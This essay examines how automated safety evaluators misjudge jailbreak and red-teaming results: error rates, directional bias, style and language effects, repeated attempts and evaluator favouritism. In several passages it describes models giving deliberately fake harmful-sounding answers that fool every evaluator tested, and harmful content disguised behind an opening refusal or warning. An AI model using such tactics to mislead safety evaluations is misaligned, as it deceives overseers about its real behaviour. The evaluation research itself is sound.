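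The change can also favour the defence. Suppose an evaluator wrongly flags 1% of plain refusals and 30% of evasive answers, and the undefended model's harmless responses are split evenly between the two, giving an overall false positive rate of 15.5%. If a defence makes 95% of the harmless responses plain refusals, that rate falls to about 2.5% and the floor falls with it. The 16% floor therefore applies to the HarmBench classifier on a particular mix of responses, and a model that refuses bluntly might score well below it.

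But some defences make refusals harder to recognise. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained models on refusals that give the reasons for declining but don't say that the model is declining. This was meant to stop models from rejecting harmless requests that sound dangerous. A phrase matcher could easily score such a refusal as a successful attack, especially if it checks only the opening words, as the rule-based evaluator in *PandaGuard* (2025) does.

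F41LUR3-F1R57 ("Failure First"), a small research project, published a case on its own website in 2026 in which its first scoring method hid the effect of a defence. The project ran ten attack scenarios against three models under four conditions, for 30 responses per condition and 120 in total. It first scored the responses with a phrase matcher and concluded that simple safety instructions had no effect on the most permissive model. It then scored the same responses with Claude Haiku 4.5.

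| Instruction to the model | Attack success by phrase matching | Attack success by Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% (15 of 30) | 33% (10 of 30) |
| One-line safety instruction | 40% (12) | 7% (2) |
| Five safety rules | 40% (12) | 3% (1) |
| Instruction to detect attacks | 30% (9) | 7% (2) |

By phrase matching, the one-line instruction cut attack success by a fifth. By the language model's verdicts, it cut it by four fifths.

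The project's explanation is that the instructions changed how the models refused. The phrase matcher checked for step-by-step formatting, content related to the attack and the absence of refusal phrases. The defended models often discussed the request at length before declining, and the matcher scored these responses as compliance. Some attacks demanded an answer in JSON, a structured data format. The defended models returned valid JSON with the action field set to "refuse", which the matcher also scored as a success for the attack. The matcher's success rate for these attacks was 100% in every condition, while the rate measured by the language model fell from 100% to 0% under the one-line instruction.

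This is weak evidence about the defences. None of the differences between conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. No person labelled the responses, so the result shows that two evaluators disagree, and the language model could be wrong too. The claim about the permissive model is especially weak. The language model found one successful attack in ten on it with no defence, one in ten under the one-line instruction and none under the five rules, so the supposed effect depends on a single response.

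The published figures also leave it unclear how much the error rates changed. If the language model's verdicts are treated as correct, the phrase matcher wrongly flagged at least 7 of the 20 harmless responses and missed at least 2 of the 10 harmful ones when there was no defence. At those minimum rates, it would have measured about 38% attack success under the one-line instruction. It measured 40%, a difference of less than one response. The JSON refusals clearly show that a defence can produce new false positives, but overall, a high and fairly constant false positive rate would have been enough to hide the effect.

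The same project later scored 498 responses from five newer models to a different attack, again without human labels. F41LUR3-F1R57 reports an average attack success rate of 86.0% using phrase matching and 1.4% using a small language model. Average kappa between the two methods was about zero. If the language model's labels were correct, the phrase matcher's J was also near zero, and the matcher could not have detected the effect of any defence, however large the test.

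A defence can even raise the measured rate of successful attacks while lowering the true rate. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (Soosahabi and Namsani, 2026) compared two defences on 50 harmful requests. One replaced suspect answers with a refusal, and the other replaced them with harmless text that looked cooperative. In tests with one attack program on the model Vicuna, the program's own evaluator counted 23 successes against the first defence and 48 against the second, while the number confirmed as harmful fell from 10 to 0. An auditor who relied on that evaluator would have chosen the less effective defence. Soosahabi and Namsani work for Keysight, a security vendor, and built the second defence to cause such errors, so ordinary defences will rarely have so large an effect.

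Models may also do something similar without a special defence. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) gave more than 80 models a choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and giving a fake answer that only sounded harmful. Many gave the fake answer. When the researchers told models to write such fakes, the answers fooled every evaluator tested, including StrongREJECT running on GPT-5-mini. The setup is artificial because the researchers offered the models the option of faking, but the paper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have described similar grading errors in their own safety tests. The evaluators' verdicts are clear false positives only if "harmful" means useful for causing harm, rather than compliant with the request.

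Unequal error rates can also reverse a comparison of two ordinary models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used language models to mark two other models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one evaluator, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). The evaluator's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. These were exam answers rather than harmful responses, but the arithmetic is the same, and the narrow interval would have given an auditor confidence in the wrong ranking.

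### When only the tone changes

False negatives can cause the opposite mistake by making a useless defence look effective. Suppose a developer trains a model to start every answer with a warning but leaves the rest unchanged. If the evaluator classifies these answers as refusals, its false negative rate rises and the measured rate of harmful answers falls, even though users receive the same harmful content.

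*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) calls such an answer "safety-washed compliance" and lists it among the cases where keyword matching most often fails. The risk is greater when the evaluator searches the whole response for refusal phrases. The main evaluator in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) counts an attack as failed if any of 30 phrases appears anywhere in the text. The paper used it on about 215,000 responses, and also reports a language model's verdicts because the matcher errs in both directions. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a matcher that also searched for phrases such as "potentially harmful" found more refusals than human annotators did.

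General language models can make this mistake too. Gao found that adding a refusal to the start of an answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the correct "harmful" verdicts from the three general models (83% for Qwen2.5-7B), but almost none of the HarmBench classifier's. If a model with a true harmful rate of 20% began adding such a refusal to every answer, Qwen2.5-7B's measured rate would fall from 4.2% to about 1.3%, assuming its false positive rate stayed the same. The defence that really cut harm by 90% lowered it to 1.2%, so an auditor could hardly tell the two apart from the measured rates.

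A filter can produce the same illusion if the developer and the auditor use the same software. Suppose a developer runs Qwen2.5-7B on every response and replaces those it flags with a refusal. An auditor who then scores the output with Qwen2.5-7B would find almost nothing harmful, because the filter has already removed everything the evaluator can detect. Yet the filter misses 83% of harmful responses, so a true rate of 20% would fall only to about 17%. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) avoided this problem by using human judges, and explains that an automated grader used as a filter would be "a perfect defense by construction". An auditor who suspects either problem needs people to read a sample of the responses that the evaluator labelled harmless, where any missed harm would be.

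## Directional bias: whether an evaluator overstates or understates harm

An evaluator's directional bias is the measured harmful rate minus the true rate, so it is positive when the evaluator overstates harm. False positives raise the measured rate and false negatives lower it, so the two kinds of error partly cancel, and the more numerous kind determines the direction of the bias. That direction depends on the model under test as well as the evaluator, so the same evaluator can overstate harm in a safe model and understate it in a dangerous one. Researchers often treat the direction as a fixed trait of the evaluator, however, and call their published rates "upper bounds" or "lower bounds" on that basis.

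### Where the sign changes

At a true harmful rate p, false positives add FPR × (1 − p) to the measured rate and false negatives take away FNR × p. Therefore

directional bias = FPR × (1 − p) − FNR × p

If no responses are harmful, the evaluator can only make false positives, and the bias equals the FPR. As p rises, there are fewer harmless responses to flag by mistake and more harmful ones to miss, so the bias falls steadily. It reaches zero when the two terms are equal, which happens at

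p = FPR / (FPR + FNR)

Below this true rate the evaluator overstates harm, and above it the evaluator understates harm.

The table applies the formula to three of the evaluators in Gao's test and to a panel of three evaluators from *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which reports an FPR of 2.3% and an FNR of 23.6% for the panel on 600 human-labelled responses.

| Evaluator | FPR | FNR | Sign changes at a true rate of | Measured rate if the true rate is 5% | Measured rate if the true rate is 60% |
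|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 16.0% | 2.6% | 86% | 20% | 65% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 12.6% | 35.2% | 26% | 15% | 44% |
| AI Security Leaderboard panel | 2.3% | 23.6% | 9% | 6% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 82.6% | 1% | 2% | 11% |

Phi-3.5-mini would report triple the actual harmful rate for a fairly safe model and miss more than a quarter of the harm in a dangerous one. The HarmBench classifier overstates harm in almost any model an auditor is likely to test. The 9% for the leaderboard's panel is approximate because the researchers chose 400 of the 600 responses to balance the panel's "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts, and sampling by verdict shifts both error rates.

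These sign-change points also depend on the responses being evaluated. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) ran eight evaluators on 1,040 responses, of which people had labelled 48 harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 992, giving an FNR of 44% and an FPR of 0.6%. With these error rates, it would switch from overstating to understating harm at a true rate of 1.4%, compared with 86% in Gao's data. The classifier reported a rate of 3.2% when the true rate was 4.6%, whereas the error rates from Gao's data would have led an auditor to expect it to overstate harm.

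An evaluator with a small directional bias can still be inaccurate. In the same test, OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones. Its measured rate of harmful responses, 5.6%, was only one percentage point too high, but 13 of its 58 flags were correct.

### Two published claims about bounds

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for models that take spoken input, which pushes the model's internal activations towards refusal while it answers. The researchers measured attack success with a small language model trained to detect compliance. They then had people label 500 of the responses without seeing the evaluator's verdict, the model's name or whether the defence was on. The evaluator wrongly flagged 43 responses as compliant and missed 3 that were. The paper concludes that its reported attack success rates are upper bounds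 on the true ones, and that the benefit of the defence is, if anything, underestimated.

The first conclusion mostly holds. The annotators labelled 314 responses safe and 186 unsafe, so the FPR is 43/314, or 13.7%, and the FNR is 3/186, or 1.6%. At these error rates, the evaluator overstates harm unless the true rate of unsafe responses exceeds about 89%. Three misses are too few to estimate the FNR precisely, but even if it were three times as high, the threshold would be about 74%, above nearly all the rates in the paper.

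It is less certain that the measured rate is an upper bound for individual results. If the false positive rate (FPR) were 13.7% in every condition, no measured rate could fall much below 13.7%. Yet with the defence on, Qwen2-Audio's measured rate was 10.8% on one set of spoken requests and 0.58% on another. The FPR must therefore vary between conditions, and the 500 labels give only its average. Some conditions in the paper have a measured rate of 0%. These results contain no false positives to offset a miss, so 0% is an upper bound only if the evaluator missed nothing.

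This variation also undermines Lin and colleagues' claim that they underestimated the defence's benefit. On the first set of requests, the defence cut Qwen2-Audio's measured rate from 51.6% to 10.8%, a drop of 41 points. If the FPR was 5% both with and without the defence, the true rate fell from about 50% to 6%, a drop of 44 points, and the claim is correct. But if the FPR was 25% without the defence and 2% with it, the true rate fell from about 36% to 9%, a drop of only 27 points, and the measured drop greatly overstates the benefit.

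All 43 false positives were responses that began with a clear refusal and went on to harmless text on the same subject, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could legitimately do instead. A defence that shortens refusals would remove such false positives, and one that makes the model explain itself more would add them. The paper would need to report errors separately for defended and undefended responses to show which effect occurred.

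*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (Said and Sani, 2025) describes its attack success rates as conservative lower bounds because its automated evaluator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, seemed to miss harm more often than it raised false alarms. Said and Sani put harmful requests to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus in English and in Hausa, a West African language, and varied whether each request referred to the past, the present or the future. The evaluator labelled 64.8% of the 1,440 responses unsafe. Against human labels for 270 of those responses, the paper reports that the evaluator had a false positive rate of 3.7% and a false negative rate of 9.6%.

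Those two percentages appear to have the wrong denominator. The paper says that the 9.6% represents 26 responses, and 26 is 9.6% of all 270. Similarly, 3.7% of 270 is 10 responses. Neither rate should be a share of the whole sample. With 10 false positives and 26 false negatives, only one set of counts fits the paper's precision of 94.4% and its kappa of 0.692, namely 167 true positives and 67 true negatives. The FPR is then 10/77, or 13.0%, and the FNR is 26/193, or 13.5%. (The paper presents the kappa as agreement between its two human experts, but the fit suggests that it measures the evaluator's agreement with the human labels.)

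With error rates this similar, the evaluator switches from overstating harm to understating it at a true rate of about 49%, whereas the printed percentages would put that point at 28%. The overall result of 64.8% is above both, so it is probably a lower bound, and the true rate was nearer 70%. But if the error rates were the same for requests about the future, the evaluator overstated harm there, because the measured rate of 42.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 41%. On the same assumption, it also overstated harm in Claude's answers to Hausa requests about the future, where the measured 23.3% would correspond to about 14%. The paper's main finding still holds, because the true contrast between past and future would be larger than the measured one.

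Dividing both error counts by the whole sample does show the direction of the bias in that sample. There were 16 more false negatives than false positives, so the evaluator understated the harmful rate by about 6 points. But 71% of the sample was harmful. If 10% had been, the same evaluator would have made about 32 false positives and 4 false negatives, and would have overstated the harmful rate. Lin and colleagues also divide by the whole sample when they give their false negative rate as 3 out of 500, although with so few false negatives the mistake hardly matters.

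### What pushes errors one way

Automated evaluators can judge harmful text to be safer when it begins with an apology. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models from 2023 and 2024 as evaluators. They gave each model two copies of the same response, one with an added opening such as "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this". The model had to say which copy was safer or call a tie, and a tie was always the right answer. GPT-4 Turbo picked the apologetic copy up to 98 percentage points more often than the original. Most of the other models also favoured the apologetic copy, but Command R strongly favoured the original and Command R Plus almost always called a tie.

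The 98% figure comes from a test in which the responses differed only in the apology. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses, that model's win rate moved by at most 15 percentage points, which is still enough to reverse many comparisons. Longer wording shifted the win rate by no more than 2.5 points, even though people often assume that language models reward length. A made-up citation never helped a response much and sometimes counted against it.

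These evaluators chose between responses instead of labelling each one, so the results don't translate directly into error rates. But the results fit Gao's finding that an opening refusal reversed many correct "harmful" verdicts. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, combining evaluators with opposite leanings reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

A harmful-sounding topic usually pushes an evaluator toward overstating harm. Lin and colleagues think this explains their 43 false positives, which the evaluator flagged even though the responses opened with refusals. An evaluator can also miss harm in a technical subject if it lacks the knowledge to recognize it. The panel in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of the harmful responses about biology but only 11% of those about hacking. Its false positive rate was highest for chemical threats, at 7.6%. A single bias figure for all subjects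 would therefore mislead an auditor who cares mostly about biological weapons.

Testers can change the direction of an evaluator's bias by choosing the score at which a response counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, one evaluator scored each response from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, the same as the human labels, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

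An evaluator may also rate models from its own developer more leniently, which Said and Sani call "kinship bias". They had GPT-4o check 150 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts. Both evaluators rated 40% of Claude's responses safe, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, while GPT-4o rated only 18% safe. However, if the 150 responses were split evenly between the three models, the difference is only four responses. GPT-4o could also be the one that was wrong.

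Better evidence comes from *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), in which language models ranked answers to medical questions. Each model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked the same answer. The models favoured other answers from their own family by about as much. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, so an auditor can't solve the problem that way. The evaluators were probably responding to the style or content of the text.

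An evaluator may appear to favour models from its own family because they give better answers, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that naive comparisons confuse this with bias. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, checked whether evaluators failed responses from their own family less often and found no strong pattern. The evidence of favouritism in safety verdicts is therefore mixed. Still, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes using a model to grade its own family's safety as a conflict of interest, and an auditor can usually avoid this by choosing an evaluator from another developer.

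### Should a regulator prefer errors towards "harmful"?

A single missed harm matters more when an evaluator is used as a filter than when it is used to test a model. Many people would say that an evaluator should err on the side of caution, and this makes sense for a filter, where each miss lets a harmful message through. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) calls a missed harmful input a "critical failure" and a false alarm a "utility loss". In a test of 10,000 responses, however, one miss lowers the measured rate of harm by only 0.01 percentage points. The serious mistake in a test is to approve a dangerous model, which takes enough misses to bring the measured rate below the limit.

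The argument's next premise is that people can correct false alarms but not misses, because they read only what the evaluator flags. I think this is the strongest part of the argument.

*Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (2026) found that GPT-4o caught only about 22% of unsafe responses in Arabic, so a test that relied on it would miss most of them. An auditor can find some of these misses by reading a random sample of the responses that the evaluator labelled harmless. If 2% of all responses were harmful, about one in 120 of those that Phi-3.5-mini passes would be harmful, and an auditor who read 500 of them would expect to find about four.

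Supporters conclude from this that a pass from a cautious evaluator can be trusted, because if the evaluator overstates harm, a model that scores below the limit must really be below it. This reasoning is sound as long as the sign-change point is above the limit, but some evaluators are so cautious that no model could pass. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) tested an older safety model that caught all 534 unsafe responses in a sample but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones, so the harm rate it measures could hardly fall below 91% for any model. The paper's own alternative missed 8 unsafe responses but wrongly flagged only 22 safe ones.

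*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses an evaluator that leans towards "harmful". Its reported false positive rate is 37.9% and its false negative rate is 16.4%, so it still misses about one harmful response in six. The benchmark grades most models by dividing their measured rate of harmful responses by a reference model's, and "Very Good" requires a ratio of 0.5 or less. Suppose the reference model's true rate is 10% and another model's is 1%. With those error rates, the evaluator would measure about 42% and 38%, a ratio of 0.9, and the safer model would get only "Good".

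The effect on the published grades is probably smaller. The average measured rates were 11% on ordinary prompts and 19% under attack, and they could not have been that low if the evaluator had also wrongly flagged 38% of harmless responses during grading. But the top grade requires a measured rate of 0.1% or less, and a false positive rate of even 1% would prevent almost any model from earning it.

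False alarms harm users when a regulator blocks a safe model, and they weaken the developer's reason to improve its safeguards. The last premise, that false alarms do little harm because the burden falls on a developer who can tolerate a delay, overlooks both effects. With the older safety model from *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, halving the true harmful rate from 20% to 10% would lower the measured rate by less than one percentage point. Developers might lower it more by removing whatever triggers the false alarms. Under Lin and colleagues' evaluator, that would mean cutting the explanations, prevention advice and legitimate alternatives that follow a refusal, which would make the model less helpful without making it safer.

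The case for caution is therefore good when people can and will read every flagged response, but much weaker for certification. If the sign-change point is above the regulatory limit, a model whose true rate exceeds the limit will also have a measured rate above it, given a large enough test and stable error rates. Under a 5% limit, the leaderboard's panel already meets this condition, and it would pass models with true rates up to about 3.6%. Phi-3.5-mini also meets it, and its additional false positives add a margin against unstable error rates, but it would fail every model, including the safe ones.

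## Why accuracy measured on one test set may not hold on another

An evaluator's false positive and false negative rates can be very different from one set of responses to another. The HarmBench classifier, for example, missed far more harm in *What Counts as Attack Success?* than in Gao's test. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured the classifier's errors on a third set, then measured them again after having a language model rewrite the same responses as stories.

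| Responses | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | 16.0% | 2.6% |
| *What Counts as Attack Success?* | 0.6% | 44% |
| Eiras and colleagues, original wording | 22% | 12% |
| Eiras and colleagues, rewritten as stories | 14% | 36% |

An overall error rate is an average over several kinds of response. Suppose a share wₖ of the harmless responses are of kind k, and the evaluator wrongly flags a share FPRₖ of them. Then

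FPR = Σ wₖ × FPRₖ

and the FNR is the same sort of average over the harmful responses. A new test may change only the shares, for example by producing more evasive answers and fewer plain refusals. A tester who knows the error rate for each kind can then recalculate the total. But a new test may also produce a kind of response that the calibration set didn't contain, and recalculation can't help with that. Either can happen when the tested model changes, or when the prompting method, the subject, the language or the style does.

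### The same harm in another style

Style is the easiest of these to isolate, because rewriting a response can leave its harmful content unchanged. Eiras and colleagues started with 100 responses, half of which three annotators had judged harmful by majority vote. A language model rewrote each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched 99% to 100% of the time.

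The bulleted lists made almost no difference to the four evaluators, but the stories did. On the stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful responses, up from 6. The share missed by ShieldGemma, a Google classifier, rose from 50% to 70%, and WildGuard's rose from 2% to 12%. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer, but its false positive rate rose from 12% to 18%.

If 20% of a model's responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier would measure a rate of 35% with its original error rates and 24% with its error rates for stories. The model would look about a third safer because of its writing style.

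These samples are small (WildGuard's increase is five responses), and all four evaluators date from 2024. The original error rates may also be too low, because most of the evaluators came out after the dataset and, as the paper notes, their developers may have trained them on the same or similar material. The evaluators won't have that advantage on an auditor's responses. Error rates measured on ordinary responses also may not hold when someone deliberately shapes responses to mislead the evaluator.

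### Four models and five prompting methods

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, is the largest test of how the tested model and the prompting method affect an evaluator. The researchers randomly picked 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests and gave them to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five prompting methods, from asking directly to automatically searching for a prompt that works.

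A version of StrongREJECT trained as a classifier scored every response from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those that scored above 0.5. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these, and paid annotators who had passed a short quiz labelled another 4,272. The researchers checked 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with the annotators 95% of the time on whether the response was harmful.

The preprint describes the resulting 6,642 responses as 1,437 harmful ones (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%). The percentages must be the wrong way round, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts themselves seem right. Annotators used a five-point scale on which 3 and above meant harmful, and the paper says that the number of responses fell as the score rose. If so, the top three scores can't cover more than 60% of the responses. (The conference abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* repeats the total without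 the split.)

For the main comparison, the researchers used a subset of 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and method, so guessing would be right half the time. They tested four evaluators (the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge), and many of the accuracy scores were close to 50%. On responses to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Those scores correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16, compared with 0.81 in Gao's test.

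Moving the cutoff for "harmful" would not have made the evaluators accurate. JailJudge's scores for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the prompting method. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at any cutoff.

The effect of the method also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests were among the hardest to judge, while the larger Gemma's were much easier. An auditor therefore can't predict an evaluator's errors on a new pairing of model and method by measuring its errors for each model and each method separately and combining the results.

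### Is it really a coin flip?

The paper concludes that evaluators do only slightly better than a coin flip in tests of this kind. This is true of the labelled sample, but that sample is unusually hard because the researchers included only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. Half the responses in the balanced subset were actually harmful, so StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on it, however well it had done over the whole test. Any evaluator that tends to make the same mistakes would also score closer to 50%.

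Suppose a test produces 9,900 harmless responses and 100 harmful ones, and StrongREJECT wrongly flags 350 of the harmless ones. A second evaluator flags 175 of those 350 but only 50 of the other 9,550 harmless responses. Its false positive rate is 50% on the 350, which are the harmless responses that people would label, but 2.3% on all 9,900. An auditor who used the 50% figure to interpret the rate of harmful responses that this evaluator measured over the whole test would greatly overestimate its false positives.

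The sample also can't give a false negative rate for a whole test, either for StrongREJECT or for the four evaluators, because nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT passed. Any harm it missed is absent from the data, and the other evaluators may have caught or missed that harm.

The researchers had a practical reason for this choice. One prompting method made as many as 10,000 attempts per request, and nearly all the unflagged responses were probably refusals or irrelevant text, so labelling them in bulk would have used up the budget on easy cases. But labelling a small random sample of them would still have allowed a rough estimate for the whole test.

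The four evaluators are also old. The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, released in 2023, and none of the four is a recent general language model given a rubric. Newer models might separate these responses better, but the study has no evidence either way.

Still, once one evaluator has flagged a response, checking it with a second evaluator of that generation adds very little. Passing flagged responses to a second classifier is therefore unlikely to save an auditor much reading time.

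Only 22% of StrongREJECT's flags in the sample were correct according to the labels, but even a good evaluator can have precision that low when harm is rare.

### How repeated attempts collect false positives

When testers count a behaviour as failed if any attempt is judged harmful, false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. With a false positive rate of 1%, 100 independent harmless responses have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one "harmful" verdict, so a model that refused all 100 attempts at each behaviour would still fail on most of them.

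The table gives the same probability for other cases. The 3.9% is JADES's rate on one of Mu's two sets of responses.

| FPR | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

To keep the probability below 5%, the false positive rate must be below roughly 5% divided by the number of attempts. That is 0.05% for 100 attempts and 0.0005% for 10,000.

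These figures assume independent errors. If errors cluster on a few behaviours, the evaluator wrongly marks far fewer behaviours as broken. For example, an evaluator could average a 1% error rate by always flagging harmless answers about one behaviour in a hundred and never flagging them for the others. After 100 attempts at each behaviour, it would still wrongly mark only 1% of behaviours as broken. Actual evaluators will fall somewhere between 1% and 63%, and testers can't tell where from the per-response rate alone. They can measure the per-behaviour rate directly by taking behaviours for which people have found no harmful response and counting how many the evaluator marks as broken after the full number of attempts.

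Repeated attempts also make comparisons between prompting methods unfair. If two methods never succeed, but one makes a single attempt and the other makes 100, the same evaluator could report success rates of 1% and 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the method that relied on repeated sampling had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the evaluator's precision for that method.

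One recommendation is to collect several flagged responses for each behaviour instead of stopping at the first. If errors were independent, it would take 13 flags at 22% precision to be 95% sure that at least one was correct. But an evaluator that misreads one answer about a behaviour will probably misread the next, so all 13 could be wrong. It would be safer for a person to read the flagged responses until they find one that is harmful, which settles the question for that behaviour.

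### Different subjects and types of request

Yang and colleagues compared seven evaluators with reference labels in seven harm categories. In 45 of the 49 combinations of evaluator and category, disagreement with the labels was higher for disguised requests in Chinese than for plain ones. The disguised set contained 8,877 versions of 538 plain requests, made using 21 types of disguise. Four models answered every plain and disguised request, which gave 35,508 responses to the disguised versions.

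But the larger share of harmful responses could by itself explain most of that increase. About 2% of the responses to plain requests were harmful, compared with 20% for the disguised ones. At the error rates measured on disguised requests, WildGuard's labels would differ from the reference labels on about 4% of responses when 2% are harmful and on 18% when 20% are.

The results for each type of disguise are better evidence because the paper reports recall and the false positive rate separately. On one type, all seven evaluators missed at least 86% of the harmful responses, and on another they all missed at least 73%. Those two types made up 6% of the responses but about a quarter of the harmful ones, so leaving them out would have lowered every evaluator's false negative rate. Over the whole set of disguised requests, the best evaluator missed 36% of the harmful responses. On a third type,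 the median false positive rate was 42%.

Error rates also varied by subject. PolyGuard disagreed with the reference labels on 32% of responses to plain requests about unethical content and 95% of responses to those about violence and terrorism. Nearly all these responses were harmless, so most of the disagreements must be false positives.

Erez and colleagues found similar variation between attack types in English. They used GPT-5.2 as the reference for the 22 attack categories in which Garak's evaluators and Grok-4.1 often disagreed. Garak's evaluators matched the reference on 72% of responses overall, but only 2% in one category and 100% in another. Grok matched it on 89% overall, 100% in some categories and 74% in another. In four of the 22 categories, Garak's mostly rule-based evaluators did better than Grok.

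The reference is also imperfect. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. Seven of the 14 disagreements were in two attack categories.

The paper also argues that an evaluator's uncertainty depends mainly on the attack type and hardly at all on the tested model, because its uncertainty intervals were equally wide for all three models. If so, auditors could reuse the error rates for each attack type on a new model. But the width of each interval comes from the evaluator's agreement with GPT-5.2 on that attack type. If the researchers pooled the three models to calculate the agreement, the widths would match automatically. In contrast, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that accuracy depended on the combination of model and method.

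One response to this variation is to test only behaviours that evaluators judge well. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that keeping the 41 behaviours with the highest accuracy, published as a benchmark called ReliableBench, raised average accuracy to 70%, from 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). This selection may suit research that compares attack methods, but an auditor can't drop a dangerous behaviour because automated evaluators often misjudge it. Some of the improvement may also be luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure the gain.

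### Ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compares automated and human verdicts across languages. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages and put them to two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third, unnamed model labelled the responses, and annotators from the national institutes checked its labels.

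The evaluator and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. They disagreed on 5% or less in English, Cantonese, Malay and Kiswahili.

Disagreement rates by language are a poor guide to which languages the evaluator understands. Prompts that tried to get past the safeguards caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, but the Cantonese test didn't include any. The two models also rarely answered fully in Cantonese. One wrote half its answers in English and most of the rest in Mandarin, so its "Cantonese" result is weak evidence of how well the evaluator judges Cantonese text.

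The percentages may not all concern harm. Annotators labelled whether each response was acceptable and, separately, whether it was a refusal. In French, they agreed with the evaluator on acceptability 97% of the time, so much of the 8.3% probably came from refusals. In Farsi, the evaluator missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response, where English refusals usually appear. French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi answers also tended to avoid a blunt "no", and an evaluator that relies on English phrasing could easily misread them.

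When the disagreement was about harm, the most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content. The evaluator often labelled these responses acceptable, which suggests that it understated harm. Some of the missed content was specific to the language. When asked in Farsi for secret defence information, the models refused, but one answer went on to recommend sharing such information through messaging apps popular with Farsi speakers, and the evaluator accepted it.

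The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) doesn't split the disagreements into false positives and false negatives, and it relies on one run per language with few annotators (only one for Farsi). It first appeared in February 2025, so the models it tested are also old. The finding that error rates differ between languages will probably stay true longer than the individual percentages.

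Others already cite the exercise when discussing different risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks and advanced cyber risks, mentions the gaps in Japanese and Telugu. The exercise covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to get past safeguards. It supports the brief's general warning, but an auditor shouldn't use the exercise's percentages for a test about biological weapons, in Japanese or any other language.

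In its next exercise, on AI agents, the network used two evaluators instead of one, and people still checked the verdicts. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the second evaluator as an additional reference point.

### When evaluators agree and are wrong

Agreement between evaluators is stronger evidence for a verdict when they make different mistakes. Erez and colleagues combined GPT-4o, Phi-4 and Grok-4.1 by majority vote. Individually, the models matched the reference labels on 85%, 82% and 89% of responses. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone. The three models must share many of their errors, although some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which GPT-5.2 supplied.

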